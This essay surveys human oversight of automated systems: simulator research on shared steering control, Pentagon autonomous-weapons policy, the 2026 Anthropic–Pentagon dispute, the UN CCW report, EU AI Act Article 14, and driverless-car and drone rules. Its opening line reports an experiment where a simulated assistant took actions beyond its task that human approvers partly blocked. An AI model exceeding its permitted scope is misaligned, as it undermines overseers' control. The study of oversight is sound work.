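Human review sometimes works, and the critique goes too far if it suggests otherwise. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Wilson and colleagues themselves want researchers to gather evidence by recording how often people override a system and observing how they work with it. Anyone who advertises a system as having a human in the loop should be able to explain what difference that person makes.

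### Measuring control

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether particular systems meet these conditions. Some have analysed crashes or interviewed users. Others have combined questionnaires with records of behaviour, for example in a computer game about firefighting with robots. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) does the same for partly automated driving.

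Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology, took part in a simulator study with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants controlled only the steering. On each drive of about 1.4 km, they overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Once during every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the rider unless the participant intervened.

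Each person did one manual drive and eight automated ones, four with each of two designs. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at the same time, each feeling or meeting the other's force. Under traded control, the automation gave way completely when the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually took over again after she stopped. These are the differences in behaviour:

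| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Strongest force the driver used | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to a collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Number of interventions | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Conflict over the wheel, smoothness, steering reversals, distance from the planned path | No clear difference |

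Shared control seems to have kept people more engaged. George and colleagues counted interventions differently in the two designs, so the counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Both designs were also deliberately simple and lacked the warnings a real car might give.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and behaviour, and the data confirmed one, which was that people felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other more. The car was following a path recorded in advance and had no understanding of the driver, so a well-tuned steering wheel can apparently create that impression by itself.

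People who took longer to react to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger movement, which may make people feel more in charge. Participants felt responsible under both designs, perhaps because the researchers had told them beforehand that they had to intervene.

The study had 24 similar participants, so it may have missed real effects, and the paper presents it mainly as a trial of the method. Like Yan's comparison of permission systems, it still gives a good reason not to rely on people's own sense of control.

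A more direct test of tracking would change the facts but keep the on-screen label the same. If the search operator approves 95 of 100 simulated swimmers labelled "87%" and 93 of 100 simulated seals with the same label, her approval has almost no effect on which objects get a raft. If she approves the same number of swimmers but only 20 seals, it has a large effect.

Tracing has to be checked by questioning people. Before the aircraft enters service, testers could separately ask the operator, the planner and the designers what the software tends to mistake for a swimmer, and who would be responsible if a raft hit someone. If each of them names someone else, the rescue service has a responsibility gap that it can still fix.

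## What the rules require of interfaces and operators

A rescue service can decide for itself whether to fix a responsibility gap in its search aircraft, but companies that build weapons, cars and many other systems have less choice because governments have written rules about what operators must be able to see and do. Most of these rules require an interface that a person can understand and use to stop the machine, but few require a human in the loop. Some also specify what the machine must do if nobody responds.

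### The Pentagon's weapons directive

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The main standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify a level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that human judgment doesn't require manual control of a weapon. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use one.

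Suppose the search aircraft carried missiles and could choose its own targets among military vehicles in a ten-square-kilometre area for an hour. Nobody would be in the loop for the individual strikes. The aircraft could still comply with the directive if a commander had made an informed decision about the area, the hour and the type of target, and if the developers had met the other requirements:

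- They have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to defeat it.
- It has to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators have to find the interface readily understandable. It must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
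- Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before anyone fields them.

Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

The interface requirements address some of the failures in earlier accidents. Clear status feedback might have reminded the Patriot officer that his batteries were in automatic mode. An off switch probably wouldn't have helped the crews, because their screens showed a missile. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person can supervise.

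### What changed in 2026

The 2023 version still appears to be in force. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, cites it and notes that it defines an operator as a person. Its definition of an autonomous weapon therefore still refers to a human, although it uses "an operator" where the 2012 version had "a human operator". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued that the definitions needed an update, which suggests that nobody had replaced them by then.

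The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued two orders in 2026 that affect autonomous weapons indirectly. In January he told officials to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to the department's contracts for AI services. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operations by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

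None of the deadlines Vincent lists changes the weapons directive, but the command could still affect how people apply it. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly, while realistic tests and senior reviews take time. If officials responded by granting more waivers, the directive would protect less even though its text had not changed.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

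The January order on contracts led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks. The company wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons with humans out of the loop. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in February that the best current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence.

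Pentagon officials replied that they didn't want to use AI for either purpose, but that a private company should not restrict lawful military decisions. When Anthropic kept its exclusions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts the use of its products in military contracts.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation the Pentagon had made under another law, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts during the litigation.

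The two sides disagreed about who should set the limit, and their limits also differed. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out weapons that the directive allows after testing and review. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the time, published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, the clause may permit many such uses, and the Pentagon could permit more by changing its policy.

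### The UN report of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they turned the meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 by consensus. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which is non-binding material for a possible agreement.

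The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the person operating it. This wording comes from Sari's analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

On the last day of the talks, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how delegates understood this paragraph. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that only a system's capability matters, not its purpose or main function. A drone that can find and attack people by itself would therefore seem to qualify even if its army always required an operator's approval.

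In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. A weapon that personnel allow to attack any tank it finds still counts as autonomous, because the weapon selects which tank to hit. If personnel send it against a particular formation they have identified, they have determined the target, and the weapon appears to fall outside the definition. A drone that follows a truck chosen by its pilot would probably fall outside it too.

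The report also requires "control and human judgement" so that people can ensure compliance with the law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, the chair added that the report specifies how people exercise this control and judgement. Italy's delegate said people could do so "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets limits before launch might therefore meet the requirement without being in the loop for each attack, as under the US directive.

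### From the December draft to the adopted report

Much of the text changed between the December 2025 draft, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the adopted report. Some provisions were removed in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, lists the control measures still in the draft at that point. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records delegates' comments on a revised version two days later.

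| Subject | December 2025 draft | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between a weapon and its components | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" in the adopted report |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" in the adopted report |
| Limits on target types, time, area and number of attacks | Included | Still in the draft on 1 September |
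| Changes to the mission | The system can't change its settings significantly without a person | Missing from the adopted report, according to France |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Automation bias | States should try to prevent it | Still in the draft on 3 September |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | Deleted from the draft by 3 September |
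| Interfaces | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Probably dropped or weakened |

Some participants at the United Nations meeting worried about the new word order in "control and human judgement", because "human" no longer modified "control". A speaker from Nottingham University asked the group to restore the earlier wording. Greece also preferred that wording, but its delegate said he could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

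The words "as feasible" in the 3 September draft could matter more. They appeared in a paragraph on what to consider when exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that armies might then declare supervision unfeasible in intense fighting, when mistakes are most likely. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that states could choose which control measures to apply.

The interface clause was never very prominent. The December draft put it under accountability, next to training and written instructions, among things that states "should provide". Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed that paragraph in March. When the chair summarised the adopted report in September, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but not interfaces, and France's delegate counted the practical implementation of accountability among the missing elements. Their remarks make it unlikely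 that interfaces have a strong place in the report, though the clause may still be there.

The evidence about limits and deactivation is slightly better. France's list of omissions doesn't include them, but Panama's delegate complained more broadly that the group had removed measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

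Even the December draft would have allowed some weapons that nobody could stop, because it called for deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. A weapon that disabled itself after an hour would have qualified, even if its operator saw a school bus after ten minutes and had no way to stop the weapon.

By August the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. "Explainable" had been removed by 3 September, which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted. An operator can often make a good decision without an explanation if she can predict what the weapon will do. The removal may matter more to testers and investigators, who need to know why a weapon behaved as it did to tell whether it will do so again.

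### When a network counts as a weapon

The phrase "operating together" may cover more than intended. Sari explains that under "functionally integrated", a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without that data, so the station wasn't part of the weapon.

Components can work together much more loosely than that. In the networks that armies are building, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. A minute later, a different sensor and launcher may do the same jobs. Sari argues that, under the adopted wording, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of machines is the autonomous weapon.

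The word "capable" widens the definition further. A radar could count as a component just because it might supply data to an autonomous weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are legal, and Sari thinks they might have to review such a radar too. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

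A broad definition of an autonomous weapon has advantages for regulating swarms. If one drone finds a person, another confirms the match and a third attacks, it would be odd if none of the three counted as part of an autonomous weapon. But a definition that might include every radar in a country would be hard to apply, and states might respond by ignoring it.

The definition probably still excludes software that only advises people. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, noted that an earlier draft wouldn't cover AI systems that support targeting decisions, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Under the new wording, whether a system is covered depends largely on what counts as intervention by a person. An analyst who spends 20 seconds approving a name does intervene, so a system like the one officers described would fall outside the definition, however little that approval achieved.

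### Where governments disagree

The states that adopted the report disagree about whether existing law is enough. Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

The United States praised the report's definition and its treatment of human judgement. Its delegate wanted voluntary exchanges about national practice and more work on how existing law applies to these weapons. At the November conference, the US preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

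Turkey joined the consensus only after a long statement of its reservations. Its delegate said that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standards and didn't require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. On that reading, a government could support the text without expecting to change any of its weapons, which helps to explain how 128 countries could agree on a text about human control.

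Austria wants a binding protocol. Its delegate said the report fell well below her country's expectations but offered a solid basis for negotiations. She added that another round of discussion without that aim wouldn't settle the remaining issues.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wants a treaty, with two rules that the August draft lacked. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

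The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects can become military targets temporarily because of how people use them. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be taking children home, and a weapon launched in between could not detect the change. Restricting the type of target removes much of this risk without requiring anyone to watch the weapon. But it would also prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, which is one reason to expect armies to resist it.

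### The decision in November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Before the Review Conference in November, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

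The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

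Supporters of a treaty gained a commitment to write an instrument, which goes further than discussing elements of one. But postponing the decision on its legal form also affects the drafting, because governments may accept strict wording on deactivation or interfaces if they expect it to be voluntary, then weaken it once others ask for a treaty. Much the same happened in the final week of the September talks.

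### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a more detailed rule on oversight for civil uses. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or helps to decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, providers have to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

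- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A stricter rule applies to systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for police and border authorities.

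A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each misses 30% of false matches, both miss only 9%. But if the software shows them the same misleading pair of photographs, they may well make the same mistake, and the share that both miss could be close to 30%.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act excludes military systems altogether. It also leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 14 wouldn't directly apply to a robotaxi or a search drone.

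Article 14 reflects much of the research on attention and trust, but it requires only that designers make oversight possible and sets no standard for how well it has to work. A company could give its reviewers a clear display, a course on automation bias and an override button, and then assign each one 1,000 decisions a day. A regulator might be able to object under the requirement for "necessary support", but a limit on the number of cases, or a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers have to catch, would be easier to enforce.

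### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a person sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. When the car needs the driver, it must signal a takeover request and keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request, then brings itself to a stop with its hazard lights on.

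At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in simulator studies, but a driver may need about that long just to work out where the surrounding cars are. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or steer by itself.

Drivers must watch the road constantly in cars that only assist them. UN Regulation 171 requires these systems to warn drivers who have looked away for about five seconds. In the Tempe crash, the operator's last glance down began about six seconds before impact, so such a warning would have come about one second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. It would have been much more useful earlier in the trip, when the operator once looked down for 26.5 seconds.

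Rules also determine who is to blame. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company that obtained approval for the system is responsible for its driving until the car has issued a takeover request and the time for responding has run out. The person then becomes responsible again. This makes it harder to use her as a moral crumple zone, if she had enough time to take over.

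### Remote supervisors of driverless cars

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving covers cars with no driver on board. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree, it has to stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The car must not follow an instruction that would endanger people, and it must stop safely if it loses its connection to the supervisor.

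This is an approval design, and the law specifies what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond, when she is wrong and when the link fails. If she doesn't respond or the link fails, the car stops. That may be safe for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block ambulances, as happened during the power cut in San Francisco.

California has since addressed part of that problem. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, companies have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can send electronic instructions to keep driverless cars out of an area. During the power cut, one call to Waymo's hotline lasted 53 minutes. A time limit is easy to check, and a company has to employ enough people to meet it.

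### Drones that lose their link

Aviation regulators have long planned for lost links. The EU's product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or end the flight while reducing the danger to people on the ground and in the air. Manufacturers can choose whether the drone returns, hovers or lands, as long as the pilot can know beforehand what it will do.

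EU rules also define an autonomous flight as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. They don't allow such flights in the "open" category, where people can fly low-risk drones without applying for permission. An operator who wants to fly autonomously has to show a regulator how she will manage the risks.

The main US rules for small drones normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, so the legal fan-out is one unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for longer flights, in which the drones would largely fly themselves while staff monitor them and step in when necessary.

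Under these rules, the rescue service would have to plan the search aircraft's route home after a lost link and show that it wouldn't endanger people on the beach. The rules on lost links don't determine whether the aircraft should first drop its raft to a possible swimmer. Aviation law mainly protects people from aircraft, so someone still has to decide how much risk to take to save the person in the water.

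### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green studied 41 policies on government software and argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can help justify the use of flawed software. Some of the policies restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to catch the software's mistakes.

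Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

Newer laws answer part of Green's objection because they don't rely on the overseer alone. The AI Act requires risk management, testing, record-keeping and an appropriate level of accuracy as well as human oversight, so a provider can't lawfully sell a very inaccurate system and count on reviewers to fix it. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

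Another reply is that people affected by a decision need someone who can listen. Software that confuses two benefit claimants with the same name may repeat the mistake every time, while an official can look at a passport. This is a good argument for a right of appeal to a person with time and authority, but a much weaker one for routine approval by an official who never meets the claimant.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers often fail but would keep them. He argues for "institutionalised distrust", meaning rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or biased and provide for others to check them. For example, an organisation could plant known errors in the overseers' work or have several people decide together. Laux's position is fairly close to Green's, since both want evidence about the person as well as the machine.

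Green wrote about government software, but his test can be applied to the other rules as well:

| Rule | What the person has to be able to do | What protects others if she fails |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Use appropriate judgement; switch functions on and off | Testing, limits on time and area, and senior review, which officials can waive |
| UN report of September 2026 | Exercise control and judgement, directly or indirectly | Nothing binding beyond existing law |
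| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | The Act's separate duties on testing and accuracy |
| UN Regulation 157 | Take over on request | The car stops itself |
| German law on driverless cars | Approve manoeuvres and switch off automated driving | The car refuses dangerous instructions and stops if it loses the link |
| EU rules on small drones | Fly the drone and intervene | The drone regains the link or ends its flight predictably |

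The vehicle and drone rules hold up best against Green's objection because they don't assume that the person will succeed. Regulators could write them this way because a car or a drone usually has a fairly safe way to stop. A benefits office has no obvious equivalent, since both paying and refusing a doubtful claim can do harm. A ship under missile attack has none either, since its crew may die if its guns don't fire. In such cases the rules depend much more on how well the person performs, so evidence of that performance is most needed there.

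Green's public review would be hard to carry out for weapons because armies keep test results secret. A legislature could still ask for a few figures that reveal little about how a weapon works, such as how often trained operators stopped simulated attacks on the wrong target and how many seconds they had to do it.
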